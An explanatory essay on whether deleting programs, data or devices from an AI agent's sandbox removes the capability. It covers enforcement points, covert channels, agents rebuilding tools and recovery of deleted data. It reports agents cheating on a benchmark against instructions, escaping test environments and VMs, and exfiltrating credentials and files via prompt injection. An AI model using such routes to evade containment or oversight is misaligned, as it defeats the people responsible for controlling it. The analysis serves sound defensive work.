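# Does removing software from an AI sandbox remove the capability?

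## What does it mean to remove a capability from a sandbox?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts by running commands and programs, not only by answering in text. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to limit what the software inside it can reach. Developers put agents in sandboxes to test them and to let them work without constant supervision. One way to restrict a sandbox is to remove something from it, such as a program, a driver, a file, a network connection or a microphone. The agent then lacks the usual means of doing something, but it may still have the capability, which means anything the agent can bring about by any route.

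Sandboxes are much older than agents. NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collects official definitions, the oldest from a bulletin of March 2000. That definition describes an untrusted application running with only "an essential set of computer permissions", usually without access to the file system or the network. Its example is a Java applet, a small program that a web page could load into a browser. An applet did one job, and someone with enough time could read its code beforehand, whereas an agent writes new programs while it works. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, a 2025 announcement from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, attributes the difficulty of sandboxing agents partly to this kind of unpredictability, since testers can't know in advance which tools a model will need or how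 well it will use them.

The model itself usually stays outside the sandbox. UK AISI's testing framework, Inspect, runs outside it and passes in the commands that the model requests. Anthropic's May 2026 post *How we contain Claude across products* describes a desktop product, Claude Cowork, that at first ran the whole agent loop (the program that carries text between the model and its tools) inside the sandbox. Engineers later moved the loop out and left only code execution inside, because a failure when the sandbox started up made the product unusable. Wherever the loop runs, deleting a program from the sandbox changes the computer that the agent works on, but the model keeps whatever it learned in training, including how such programs work.

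Developers can supervise an agent instead of restricting its environment, and Anthropic tried that first. Its coding product, Claude Code, asked users for permission before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved roughly 93% of the requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Training and filters also help, but in Anthropic's words they "shape only what the agent tends to do". A restriction on the environment is supposed to hold regardless of those tendencies, so it matters whether a given restriction does.

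### Four kinds of sandbox

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much the agent's programs share with the rest of the machine. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware. Every other program has to go through it to open a file, send data over a network or record from a microphone.

A restricted process shares nearly everything with its host. It is an ordinary program with a list of rules attached, and the host's kernel refuses any request that breaks them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox like this for Claude Code, with one boundary around files and another around the network. The agent can read files, can write only inside its workspace, and has no network access by default. Anthropic reports that permission prompts fell by 84%. The list of rules is the weak spot, because an agent that writes its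 own programs keeps producing new ones that the rules must cover. The documentation of gVisor, a system for isolating containers, recommends such lists where a program needs little from the kernel, but warns that it can be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to write a reliable policy for "arbitrary, previously unknown applications".

A container has its own files and libraries, so from the inside it looks like a separate computer. NIST (2017) describes containers as a form of operating system virtualization combined with software packaging. However, *The Ideal Versus the Real* (2019), a history of virtual machines and containers, points out that a container shares its host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel is also a flaw in the container's isolation. gVisor reduces this risk by placing a substitute kernel between the sandboxed program and the host. The substitute receives the program's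 requests and never passes them straight through to the host. Anthropic uses gVisor to run the code that Claude writes on claude.ai.

A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on a hypervisor, software that presents each guest operating system with virtual hardware. According to NIST, the hypervisor is responsible for mediating access to the physical processor, memory, network and storage, and for keeping the virtual machines on one host apart. Code in Claude Cowork runs inside a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel and file system, and can see only the host folders that the product shares with it. UK AISI offers virtual machines for its high-risk tests. Companies that looked at Cowork found that their own security software, running on the host, couldn't see inside the virtual machine. *The Ideal Versus the Real* lists hardware that virtual machines on one host still share, including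 the processor, memory, cache and devices.

An air-gapped computer is a separate machine with no network connection to anything outside. *Cloud Security* (Wheeler, 2014) lists physically separate machines alongside virtual machines, containers and ordinary user accounts as alternative ways to isolate software. A separate machine is the only option listed in which the agent's programs share no processor or memory with anyone else's. People still need to move data in and out, often on a USB drive, and the computer still sits in a room and draws power from the wall.

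Developers can nest these, for instance by running a container inside a virtual machine on an air-gapped computer. So the name of a sandbox gives only a little information about which restrictions apply, or where.

### Five kinds of removal

Suppose a developer sets aside a laptop as a sandbox for an agent. Before starting the agent, the developer deletes the network tools and the driver for the wireless chip, erases a file containing the answers to the agent's task, disables the microphone, and opens the case and takes out the speaker. In ordinary speech, the developer has removed the network, the answers, the microphone and the speaker, but the wireless chip and the microphone are still in the laptop, and only the speaker has been physically taken out.

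Deleting a program removes a file of instructions. This applies to the network tools and to the driver, which is the program the operating system uses to operate a particular device. Deleting them leaves the wireless chip and its antenna in the laptop.

Withdrawing a permission leaves the program, file or device in place, but other software blocks the agent from using it. The owner of the laptop, for example, could have left the network tools installed and added a rule against using them. Permissions can be fine-grained. Claude Cowork can share a folder with its virtual machine as read-only, as readable and writable, or as readable and writable with deletion forbidden. UK AISI's protocol instead classifies restrictions by whether they limit the agent's tools, protect the host machine or control the network. A developer might pursue any of those aims by deleting software, withdrawing a permission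 or physically altering the hardware.

Unlike removing a tool, erasing data is meant to keep the agent from knowing something. An agent might make a replacement for a missing tool, but with the answer file, the worry is that the data still exists, either as a copy elsewhere or as data remanence, which is data that physically remains on a storage device or in memory after deletion.

People usually use the same word for disabling a device and taking it out. The laptop's speaker has been taken out and is on a shelf, while its microphone is disabled but still in the case. "Disabled" could mean that the owner clicked a setting, deleted a driver, changed the firmware (software stored in a device that controls how it behaves) or flipped a switch that breaks the circuit.

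Cutting a physical path means removing whatever carries a device's signal without changing the device. Examples include unplugging a network cable, moving a machine out of radio range, and enclosing it in a metal box. The laptop's owner has not cut any physical path.

Data can also be kept out of the sandbox from the start, which is a strong protection because it leaves nothing there to recover. Anthropic makes this point about credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to an account. A careless user, an inventive model or an outside attacker can't take credentials out of a sandbox they never entered. Claude Cowork therefore keeps the user's credentials on the host and gives the virtual machine a token with narrower rights, which lasts for one session and can be revoked separately. The agent can still reach whatever the token unlocks. Similarly, if the owner of the laptop had prepared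 the task on another machine, there would have been no answer file to erase, and the agent couldn't have recovered the answer from the disk. The answer might still have been on the internet, or a good model might have worked it out.

### The confinement problem

The discussion so far concerns what the agent can access, but the other half of the question is what it can send out. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a service, meaning a program that somebody else owns, and wants to be sure that the service can't pass the data to its owner. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem. The customer can see bad output, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Under Lampson's standard, a program may stop working when confined, as long as it can't leak. The problem is much the same when the service is code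 written by an agent and the customer is the developer.

Lampson listed ways a service could leak a customer's data to the service's owner. The service could store the data and hand it over the next time its owner calls. It could write the data to a file or send it in a message to another program. It could hide a little information in the bill, which the owner has to see. Or it could vary its load on the computer, which another program running at the same time could detect by measuring performance. Lampson grouped these paths into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, "those not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the system.

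Removing software can't stop a program from communicating through the load it puts on the machine. Load was not installed as a means of communication, so there is nothing to uninstall, and any program that runs creates some. Noise doesn't prevent this communication either. Lampson noted that as long as the effect on performance is greater than zero, an encoding from information theory can get the message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

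Total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program, would be enough to prevent leaks. Lampson called it "quite impractical", because even innocuous requests to the operating system can leak information. A workable rule lets a confined program call another program if that program is also confined or if the customer trusts it. The operating system cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it to block every channel through which information could leak. Lampson thought the number of channels "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and doubted that any rigorous method would find them all in even a moderately complex system.

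For the covert channels, Lampson proposed that the customer decide in advance what the program's load should look like and that the operating system enforce it, by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. If that is too inefficient, the customer can accept some leakage and put a bound on the channel capacity, the highest rate at which the channel can carry information reliably. Steven Lipner addressed efficiency in a 1975 reply. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that developers can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel seems to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

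Lampson's term has since broadened. In NIST's glossary, a *covert channel* is any unintended or unauthorized channel inside a system through which "two cooperating entities" transfer information against the security policy, including some of what Lampson counted as storage. The core meaning is still a path not meant for communication that software inside a system deliberately uses to send information. That meaning applies to signals that leave the machine as well as to programs communicating within it.

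A side channel, which needs no such software, is information that a working system gives off unintentionally, for example through sound, radio waves or timing. Lampson didn't use the term, but his load example supplies the idea. Even if the service is honest and its load varies only because some inputs take more work than others, anyone who measures the load learns something about the inputs. NIST's entry for *side channel* lists execution time, memory, power consumption and electromagnetic emanations, and gives cryptographic keys as a common target. The physical effect can be the same as in a covert channel, but a covert channel needs a deliberate sender and a receiver that knows what to look for, while a side channel needs only an observer. An agent in a sandbox could send through a covert channel or measure another program's side channel.

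### A test for removals

All these measures fall into two groups, depending on whether any software the agent runs could reverse them or work around them. If it could, the measure is an obstacle that takes the agent effort to overcome. If it couldn't, the next question is what that depends on.

"Any software" includes programs that the agent writes or brings in from elsewhere, as well as those already on the machine. The standard is this strict because a test that counted only the obvious software would mostly measure how well the owner had guessed what the agent would use. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at "finding unexpected paths to a goal", often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

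Often an agent's software can't reverse a measure because other software prevents it. Suppose a developer blocks the network with a rule inside a virtual machine. An agent that gains root (full administrator rights) there can delete the rule. If the developer enforces the rule from the host instead, root inside the virtual machine isn't enough to remove it, and the rule depends on the security of the hypervisor and the other host software behind it. A restriction's enforcement point is the place where it takes effect. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Claude Cowork's virtual machine. It enforces two of them outside the virtual machine's kernel, where they would still work if an agent gained root. The virtual machine itself enforces the other four. Lampson's trusted operating system is an early example of the same dependence on other software, since the confinement holds if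 the trusted part works correctly.

A physical guarantee is a limit that no software can lift as long as the hardware hasn't changed since it was inspected. The guarantee can fail if someone later plugs in a new part, or if the inspection missed a part that was already there.

Obstacles can still be useful, because getting around them takes time and failed attempts can leave traces. Lampson remarked that a misbehaving program might well be trapped by its own attempt to escape. The test is about what is possible, but a developer may also reasonably care about what is likely.

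Knowing that the owner "removed" something from the laptop isn't enough to apply the test. We also need to know whether the owner overwrote the answer file or only deleted its name from a folder, whether the agent has administrator rights, whether the wireless chip still has power, and how the owner disabled the microphone. No command can put the speaker back in the case, but the relevant capability is making a sound that something else can pick up, and other parts of the laptop may be able to do that.

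## If a program or driver is deleted, can an agent replace it?

An agent usually can, as long as it can run new code. When the laptop's owner deletes the network tools, the processor that ran them remains and can run the same instructions from any other file. In 1936, Alan Turing described a single machine that can do the work of every other computing machine, given a description of the machine to imitate. Ordinary computers are machines of this kind, within the limits of their memory and speed. So a computer that accepts new code can in principle run any program it has run before.

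Blocking new program files doesn't stop an agent from replacing a deleted program, because most computers have several interpreters, which are programs that read text and carry it out as instructions. If the interpreter for the Python scripting language stays on the laptop, for example, the agent can write the missing tool as an ordinary text file. The owner could remove the interpreters too, but running code is most of what an agent is for.

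Programmers have known all this for decades. It made little practical difference to sandboxes while rewriting a serious program took a skilled person weeks.

### Getting the program back

The easiest way to replace a program is to fetch another copy. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models 200 finished programs with their documentation and asked them to write source code that did the same things. The main test allowed no internet access, but in a side experiment the researchers gave four models access and told them not to cheat. A panel of AI judges flagged three of the four for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the original source code. These figures are rough because the judges often disagreed, but an agent with a network connection clearly has little need to rebuild a well-known program. Agents have also restored links to code repositories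 that testers had removed.

Without a network, the agent has to write the program itself, and the main ProgramBench results, from May 2026, make that look hard. None of the nine models fully rebuilt a single program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Models did better on small command-line utilities than on large systems such as the video converter FFmpeg. However, each attempt was limited to six hours, and Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program.

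The same model did much better with a larger budget on *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built by the research group Epoch AI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The agent has to rebuild a program without its source code or internet access, though it can run the original and read its documentation. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, and about a third of the tests are hidden. Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251, failing one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would have needed between 2 and 17 weeks. The two benchmarks use different programs, so the budget may not explain the whole difference.

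Results on MirrorCode have also improved quickly. According to its developers, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Opus 4.7 led with 56% and that every model still failed the most complex tasks, though stronger models have come out since.

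MirrorCode is easier than replacing a deleted program in one respect, because the agent can keep running the original to see what it does. It is harder in another, because the agent has to reproduce everything, including the exact spacing of the output. An agent that has lost a network tool needs only the one or two functions its task requires, and small formatting errors don't matter. Epoch AI also warns that models have probably seen these open-source programs in training and may partly remember them. This is a flaw in the benchmark, but it is also a risk for a sandbox, because an agent that remembers a deleted program can write it out again.

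The owner might also delete the compiler, the program that turns source code into the machine code that a processor runs, but at least one model can produce working machine code without it. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?*, gave six models small finished programs, each about 1,500 bytes long and written out as ones and zeros. The models had one attempt, with no tools, to change how a program behaved, for instance by adding a guard against division by zero. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 491 of 500 runs, and nearly all its failures were a single bit away from what a compiler would have produced. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 48%, which rose to 98% when the prompt included a disassembler listing, a translation of the machine code into readable instructions. The other four models solved at most 38% even with the listing. No task required changing more than 49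 bytes, which is far less than writing a large program in machine code would require.

### What still limits the agent

A rewritten program has only the rights of whoever runs it. If the original ran with administrator rights and the agent doesn't have them, the agent's copy can't do everything the original did. This matters most for drivers, because many of them run inside the kernel, where an ordinary user can't add code. Some drivers run outside the kernel as ordinary programs. Phoronix reported that Anush Elangovan, AMD's vice president of AI software, used Claude Code to help write one for AMD graphics chips entirely in Python. But the kernel still controls which programs can open the device, so an agent without that permission can't use even a working driver.

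An agent can write a new driver for a wireless chip, but it can't replace the chip itself. If the owner has removed the chip, or the chip's own firmware has switched it off, the new driver may have no hardware to control. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor determines what hardware appears to exist. If it presents no network card, the agent is in much the same position as it would be on a laptop with no wireless chip, as long as the hypervisor works correctly.

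Writing a driver also takes knowledge of the device, which its manufacturer may never have published. In *Rebuilding brcmfmac Wi-Fi driver with the help of AI*, Varankin describes wanting to run FreeBSD on a 2016 MacBook Pro whose Wi-Fi didn't work under that operating system. According to OSTechNix, he first asked Claude to adapt the existing Linux driver, but that failed, and the version that worked began with a written specification. That driver connects to password-protected networks on both common Wi-Fi bands but remains experimental. Varankin doubts that current AI can produce "something reliable in one go", though he thinks the tools can greatly increase a developer's output. He had full control of the machine and a Linux driver to learn from, and he guided the AI. An agent in a sandbox may have none of these advantages beyond what it remembers of the Linux driver.

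The agent's knowledge may be out of date, because the Linux kernel keeps changing the interfaces that drivers use. In *Keeping Up with the Kernel*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to update old drivers for newer kernels. A DeepSeek model matched the kernel developers' fix in 41.0% of tasks where the old driver no longer compiled, but in only 3.3% of tasks where it still compiled.

Both numbers are imperfect estimates of the chance that an agent could get a device working. Some of the patches that differed from the developers' fix were acceptable alternatives, and a driver that still compiles may not need an update to do its job. But a driver can also compile and still contain errors. Yang and colleagues describe an automated rule that converted seven drivers for LED lights and introduced a memory error into four of them. Those errors stayed in Linux for more than four years.

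Spending more money can make up for some of these difficulties. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, found that teams of agents did better on ProgramBench than single agents, at three to seven times the cost. The gains were largest on easy tasks. Extra agents helped most when they explored the original program before anyone wrote code. A team that used them only for this scored as well as one that used them throughout, at half the cost. The researchers attribute this to the models being unable to see inside the program and having to discover its behaviour by experimenting. This suggests that much of the difficulty is finding out what a program does, and an agent can't experiment on a program that has been deleted. So deleting an obscure in-house tool probably removes the capability more effectively than deleting a famous,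 well-documented one.

### Does stripping out unused code help?

Security engineers also delete software to remove flaws that an attacker might use. A program can contain a lot of code that a given user never needs, and removing that code is called debloating. For an agent in a sandbox, debloating matters mainly for programs the agent doesn't control, such as one that relays its network traffic. The agent doesn't need to hijack its own programs, since it can write new ones.

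Attacks that reuse existing code are a reason for caution. In 2007 Hovav Shacham showed that an attacker who finds a suitable flaw in a running program may not need to add any code to it. The attacker can recombine short fragments of the code already there, and a large enough body of code for x86 processors contains enough fragments to carry out any computation. Earlier attacks of this kind called whole functions, so defenders could hope to block them by deleting the dangerous ones. Shacham's attack didn't depend on any particular function, and many of the fragments it used were sequences that no programmer had intentionally written.

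Researchers then began to judge debloating tools by how many usable fragments they removed. Michael Brown and Santosh Pande challenged this measure in *Is Less Really More?* (2019). They found that debloating could remove a large share of the fragments and still leave enough for an attacker to build a working attack. In some cases it made matters worse by introducing new fragments that were useful to an attacker. They proposed measuring the quality of the remaining fragments instead of counting them. The amount of code removed is a poor guide to how much safer a program has become, though their result doesn't show that debloating is useless.

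Deletion does prevent some attacks, because an attacker can't exploit a flaw in a program that isn't on the machine. This helps most when the program ran with more rights than the agent has, since the agent's replacement would lack those rights and couldn't recreate the danger. Deletion also prevents casual use. An agent that isn't trying to get around anything will often use whatever tool is available, and if the tool is missing, it may do the task another way or report that it can't. An agent that does rebuild the tool has to write and run new code, which a monitor can look for. If the owner has deleted every network tool from the laptop, a new one is a clear sign that something is wrong.

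### Where the restriction takes effect

Suppose the laptop's owner tries to keep the agent off the network by deleting the network tools and setting the router to drop all traffic from the laptop. The agent can write new tools to replace the deleted ones, but the router will drop their traffic too. Where the restriction is enforced therefore matters more than what the owner deletes.

Anthropic designed Claude Cowork with this in mind. The product has six isolation mechanisms, four inside the virtual machine and two outside it. Anthropic deliberately keeps the inside four minimal and relies on the outside two for the rest of the isolation, because an agent with root couldn't undo those two.

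An agent can sometimes influence the process that enforces its sandbox, even when that process runs outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, an outside process decides whether to apply the sandbox to each command. Anthropic acknowledges that this process can run a command without the sandbox because of a persuasive prompt injection (instructions an attacker has planted in something the agent reads) or because a tired user clicks "approve". The first version of Cowork had no such process, so nothing in it had the authority to make an exception.

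Restrictions on the environment also have to cover cases that the model's safeguards miss. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a routine-looking prompt that included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing traffic could have stopped the transfer.

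Even a restriction in the right place can permit too much. Cowork lets traffic out only to a list of approved addresses. The list includes Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude, because Cowork can't work without it. An outside report showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload the user's other files through the API to an attacker's Anthropic account. A proxy, a program that relays and checks traffic, let the files through because their destination was on the list. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox had "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

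Anthropic now suggests thinking of each entry on the list as a grant of capability, because approving an address approves every function that the agent can reach there, including file uploads. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) says more generally that sandboxing determines whether an agent can reach a resource, but that what the agent may do there needs a separate control.

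Anthropic fixed the problem with another proxy, which passes requests to the API only if they carry the token issued to that virtual machine. This proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish requests from Cowork from any others. This makes it weaker than the two outer mechanisms. It should stop Claude from following a stranger's instructions if Claude has ordinary user rights, but an agent with root would control the virtual machine that runs the check.

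### What a proof of isolation covers

A restriction enforced from outside is only as reliable as the software enforcing it. Researchers have gone a long way towards proving that one such piece of software, the seL4 kernel, is correct. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to essential functions such as keeping programs apart and letting them communicate. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof, with every step checked by computer, that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as its formal specification requires. Linux, by comparison, has tens of millions of lines.

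Later proofs extended this result to the compiled machine code on some processors. Other proofs showed that the kernel prevents programs from changing or reading one another's data without permission, provided whoever sets up the system assigns permissions correctly. An agent confined by seL4 would therefore find no programming errors in the parts of the kernel that the proof covers.

The proofs don't cover drivers and other programs that run outside the kernel, and the original proof assumed that some start-up and low-level code was correct. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as documented, and that any device able to write directly to memory is either trustworthy or under control. The proof about reading data leaves out timing, so it doesn't rule out Lampson's covert channel through the load on the computer.

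Hardware hasn't always met these assumptions. Researchers have found memory chips that let a program change data it had no permission to write, and processors that let a program read the kernel's data. With faults like these, isolation can fail even though the kernel's code is correct and the proof about it still holds. By the test for removals, a verified kernel is therefore still not a physical guarantee, although it leaves far less to trust than an ordinary one.

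### Are ordinary virtual machines enough?

Most sandboxes run on kernels and hypervisors that have no such proof. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had left test environments and reached outside systems, sometimes through previously unknown software flaws and sometimes through network access left open by mistake (Axios, *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*; Green, 2026, *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*). Security specialists disagree about whether better-run virtual machines would be enough.

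Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, says that a virtual machine won't contain an AI agent. He quotes Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, who expected the model GPT 5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine and found that "the frequency and manner of its success removed all doubt". Dinaburg says the model could break out because an off-the-shelf virtual machine exposes too much code to the agent, and even a harmless-looking feature such as a display adds more.

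Removing the virtual display, for example, helps if the developer does it from the host's side. The hypervisor provides the display, so the agent can't put it back from inside the virtual machine. Deleting only the display driver inside the virtual machine would leave any flaw in the hypervisor's own display code in place.

The experts Axios interviewed blame the people who built the test environments. Aviv Nahum, chief executive of Above Security, called the incidents "preventable security mistakes". Robert Costello of Merlin Group said he would expect the leading AI companies to set the standard for systems that assume human error. Anthropic's experience gives this view some support. The standard hypervisors and gVisor held up across its products, but the proxy Anthropic had written itself failed. Anthropic rates the isolation of virtual machines as "Excellent (with correct setup)" in its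 documentation.

These views are largely compatible. A flawless hypervisor doesn't help if someone leaves the network connected, and careful configuration doesn't remove an unknown flaw from the hypervisor. But Anthropic's record comes mostly from products in which Claude writes code or does office work, while Dinaburg tested a model built for cybersecurity. For an agent like that, Dinaburg's result seems the better guide, and I wouldn't expect correct setup alone to be enough. His warning is about off-the-shelf virtual machines, though, and may apply less to ones deliberately built with very few virtual devices.

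Whiteley (2026) argues in *The AI escape is a red herring* that the real problem is that we can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one. This makes it harder to argue that the failures were preventable, because a mistake is much easier to recognise after an agent has found it.

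## When data is deleted, is it gone?

An agent may be able to rewrite a deleted program, but it can't rewrite a file of answers it has never seen. Once the laptop's owner deletes the answer file, the agent has to find the old data, which usually stays on the drive for a while. Whether the agent can read it depends on how the owner erased it, what kind of drive the laptop has and what permissions the agent has. Much of the research on recovering deleted data doesn't apply to an agent, because the recovery methods start with someone taking the drive apart.

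### What deletion does

A drive holds data in numbered slots called sectors. The file system, a part of the operating system, keeps an index of which sectors belong to which file. When someone deletes a file, the file system normally removes the index entry and marks the sectors as free. According to Jetico's *NIST SP 800-88 Guidelines for Media Sanitization Explained* (2021), a guide from a company that sells erasure software, the contents stay on the drive until new data overwrites them. This persistence, called data remanence, can last for seconds or years.

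On a magnetic disk, a sector number normally corresponds to a fixed place on a platter. If a program writes new data to that sector, the drive magnetizes the same spot and the old contents are lost. Overwriting a file before deleting it therefore usually destroys its contents, but it can miss data in a worn-out sector that the drive has stopped using. Some recent disks also overlap their tracks to fit more data, and may write new data elsewhere, leaving the old data in place.

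Solid-state drives always write new data to a different location from the old data, because flash memory can't overwrite data in place. *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (Wei, Grupp and colleagues, 2011) explains that flash chips store data in pages, which are grouped into blocks of typically 64 to 256. Writing to a page can change a 1 to a 0 but not a 0 to a 1. To restore the 1s, the drive has to erase the entire block, including pages that are still in use.

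Doing that for every small change would be very slow. Instead, the drive's firmware writes the new version to an empty page and updates a map, the flash translation layer, which links each sector number to a place on the chips. A program that reads the sector gets the new contents. The old version stays on a page that no sector number leads to. The drive erases it later, when it runs short of empty blocks and clears some old ones.

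Solid-state drives need spare room for this. The ones Wei and colleagues tested had 6% to 25% more flash than their advertised capacity. The firmware also creates more copies when it moves data during routine maintenance. When the researchers put 1,000 small files on a drive and took it apart, they found up to 16 stale copies of some files.

An operating system can also send a solid-state drive a command called TRIM, which marks a deleted file's sectors as free. Many drives then return zeros to any program that reads those sectors, but the data may remain in the flash until the firmware erases it. Wei and colleagues found that TRIM had no reliable effect on security.

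### Taking drives apart to check

Wei and colleagues tested whether erasure methods used on magnetic disks also worked on solid-state drives. They filled each drive with a recognisable pattern, in which every 88-byte piece had an identifying number and a checksum, and then applied an erasure method. Because the map hides old copies from a normal read, they dismantled the drive and read the flash chips directly with equipment they had built.

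Researchers collected 12 drives and tried the erase command built into the firmware. It should have been the most reliable method, since the manufacturer knows where the drive stores data. Eight drives reported that they supported the command, but one encrypted its contents, so the researchers couldn't check the result. Of the other seven, four erased their data reliably. Two had a bug that made the command fail unless the firmware had recently been reset, though they correctly reported the failure. The last drive reported success even though all its data was intact, and a computer could still open its file system.

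Overwriting the whole drive did somewhat better. Two passes were usually enough, but one drive still held about 1 GB, or 1% of its data, after 20 passes. On some drives, a single pass in random order would have taken between two and six days.

The researchers tested 13 published procedures for erasing a single file, many of them government standards, and none removed the whole file in every trial. On solid-state drives, between 0.01% and 76% of the file survived, depending on the procedure and the trial. On a USB drive, as much as 85% survived. These figures are minimums because the researchers tried several procedures on each drive, and one could destroy data that another had missed. Deleting files and then overwriting all the free space 100 times still left at least 79% of the deleted data on a solid-state drive.

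Erasing a single file is what the laptop's owner needs to do, because erasing the whole drive would also remove the operating system.

Wei and colleagues thought that people's confidence in overwriting magnetic disks was probably justified. They had worked closely with several government agencies and knew of no public demonstration of anyone recovering data in bulk from a fully overwritten disk, though they acknowledged that someone might have done it in secret.

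The drives in this study are now at least 15 years old, and seven is a small sample, so we can't infer from the results how often erasure fails today. SNIA's *Is the Data Really Gone?*, a 2022 presentation from a storage industry association, classes the older command that Wei and colleagues tested as a simple overwrite. That command covers only the locations that sector numbers lead to, so physical copies may survive elsewhere. A newer command, Sanitize, covers the other locations too, and all three main standards for connecting drives now include it. Sanitize was still a draft in 2011, and none of the 12 drives supported the version the researchers looked for.

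Researchers are still looking for a good way to erase part of a solid-state drive. Wei and colleagues proposed that the firmware destroy an old page immediately by turning its remaining 1s into 0s. This caused no errors on chips that store one bit per memory cell, but on most of the denser chips it eventually damaged other data in the same block. *Page-Overwrite Data Sanitization in 3D NAND Flash* (2025) tests overwriting on newer commercial chips, which stack their cells in layers, and proposes its own method. Its introduction describes standard methods as often inadequate and cites a report by Blancco, another seller of erasure software, which found recoverable data on 42% of supposedly sanitized solid-state drives bought on eBay. We can't tell from that percentage how many of the drives were faulty and how many of the sellers had used the wrong method.

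### What can an agent read without opening the drive?

The equipment that Wei and colleagues used to read the chips cost $1,000 to build, and they thought a simpler version would cost as little as $200. A person who has an unencrypted drive can therefore recover stale copies from it cheaply. An AI agent can't take the drive apart, so it has to read it through the same connection as any other program.

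Ordinary programs open files by name, and a deleted file no longer has one. To search the free sectors, a program needs direct access to the drive, which operating systems normally reserve for administrators. If the owner only deleted the answer file, an agent with root may be able to recover it, unless TRIM has already made the drive return zeros. An agent with ordinary user rights usually can't search the free sectors. In that case, the missing permission protects the answers, and deletion alone would not be enough.

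If the owner overwrote the file's sectors, even an agent with root reads only the new contents. On a solid-state drive, the old version may still be on the chips, but the firmware provides no normal way to reach it. Wei and colleagues list undocumented commands and altered firmware among the ways someone might recover such data. Because software inside the drive hides the old copy, overwriting a file on a solid-state drive is an obstacle by the test for removals, though a much bigger one than ordinary deletion.

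Often the agent doesn't need to recover the deleted file, because another copy still exists. The program that created the answers may have saved a temporary copy, a backup may include them, and a version history is designed to keep old versions. Some file systems also write every change to new sectors, so overwriting a file can leave the original data intact even on a magnetic disk.

A virtual machine limits what the agent can search. Its drive is usually a large file on the host, and root inside the virtual machine gives access to that file's contents but not to the rest of the host's drive. If the owner deleted the answers inside the virtual machine, the agent may be able to recover them. But if the owner deleted them on the host and then gave the virtual machine a new, empty drive, the agent would have to get past the hypervisor before it could try to recover them. If the owner instead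 made the virtual drive by copying an old drive sector by sector, the copy also contains the remains of files deleted from the old drive.

### Data left in memory

A computer's working memory can keep its contents for a while after the power goes off. In 2008, J. Alex Halderman and colleagues showed that ordinary memory chips kept their contents for seconds or minutes without power, longer than most people assumed, and for much longer when cold. At about −50 °C, fewer than 1% of the bits had typically changed after ten minutes. The researchers used this to recover the keys of several popular disk encryption systems, which have to keep the key in memory while the disk is in use.

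This attack requires someone to get hold of the computer while it is on or very soon after it is turned off. Shutting it down and waiting a few minutes at room temperature normally defeats the attack. Some newer processors also encrypt everything in memory with a key that they lose when the power goes off. An agent inside a sandbox can't chill the memory chips or move them to another machine, and it stops running when the computer is turned off. While the computer is on, the operating system normally clears memory before giving it to a different program.

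Some graphics processors didn't clear all of their memory between programs. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of Trail of Bits disclosed a flaw they named LeftoverLocals. Graphics processors have small areas of fast memory where programs keep intermediate results. On affected processors from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination Technologies, a program could read what another program had left there. This required no special equipment or administrator rights, only permission to run code on the same processor.

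Sorensen and Khlaaf demonstrated the flaw on a language model running on an AMD card. About 181 MB leaked per question, enough to reconstruct the model's answers with high accuracy. Data could also leak between containers. They found no leak on the Nvidia processors they tested.

Clearing the memory between programs fixes the problem, but manufacturers introduced this fix unevenly. Apple fixed its newest processors, but some older devices were still vulnerable when the researchers published. Qualcomm and Imagination released patches. AMD announced a protective mode that administrators would have to switch on. Until a machine has a fix, its owner can avoid the problem by not letting the agent share a graphics processor with programs that handle confidential data.

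LeftoverLocals is the more worrying of these two discoveries where agents are concerned, because it needed only the ability to run code, which developers deliberately give agents. Halderman's attack recovers more valuable data, but a person has to carry it out.

### How much effort should recovery take?

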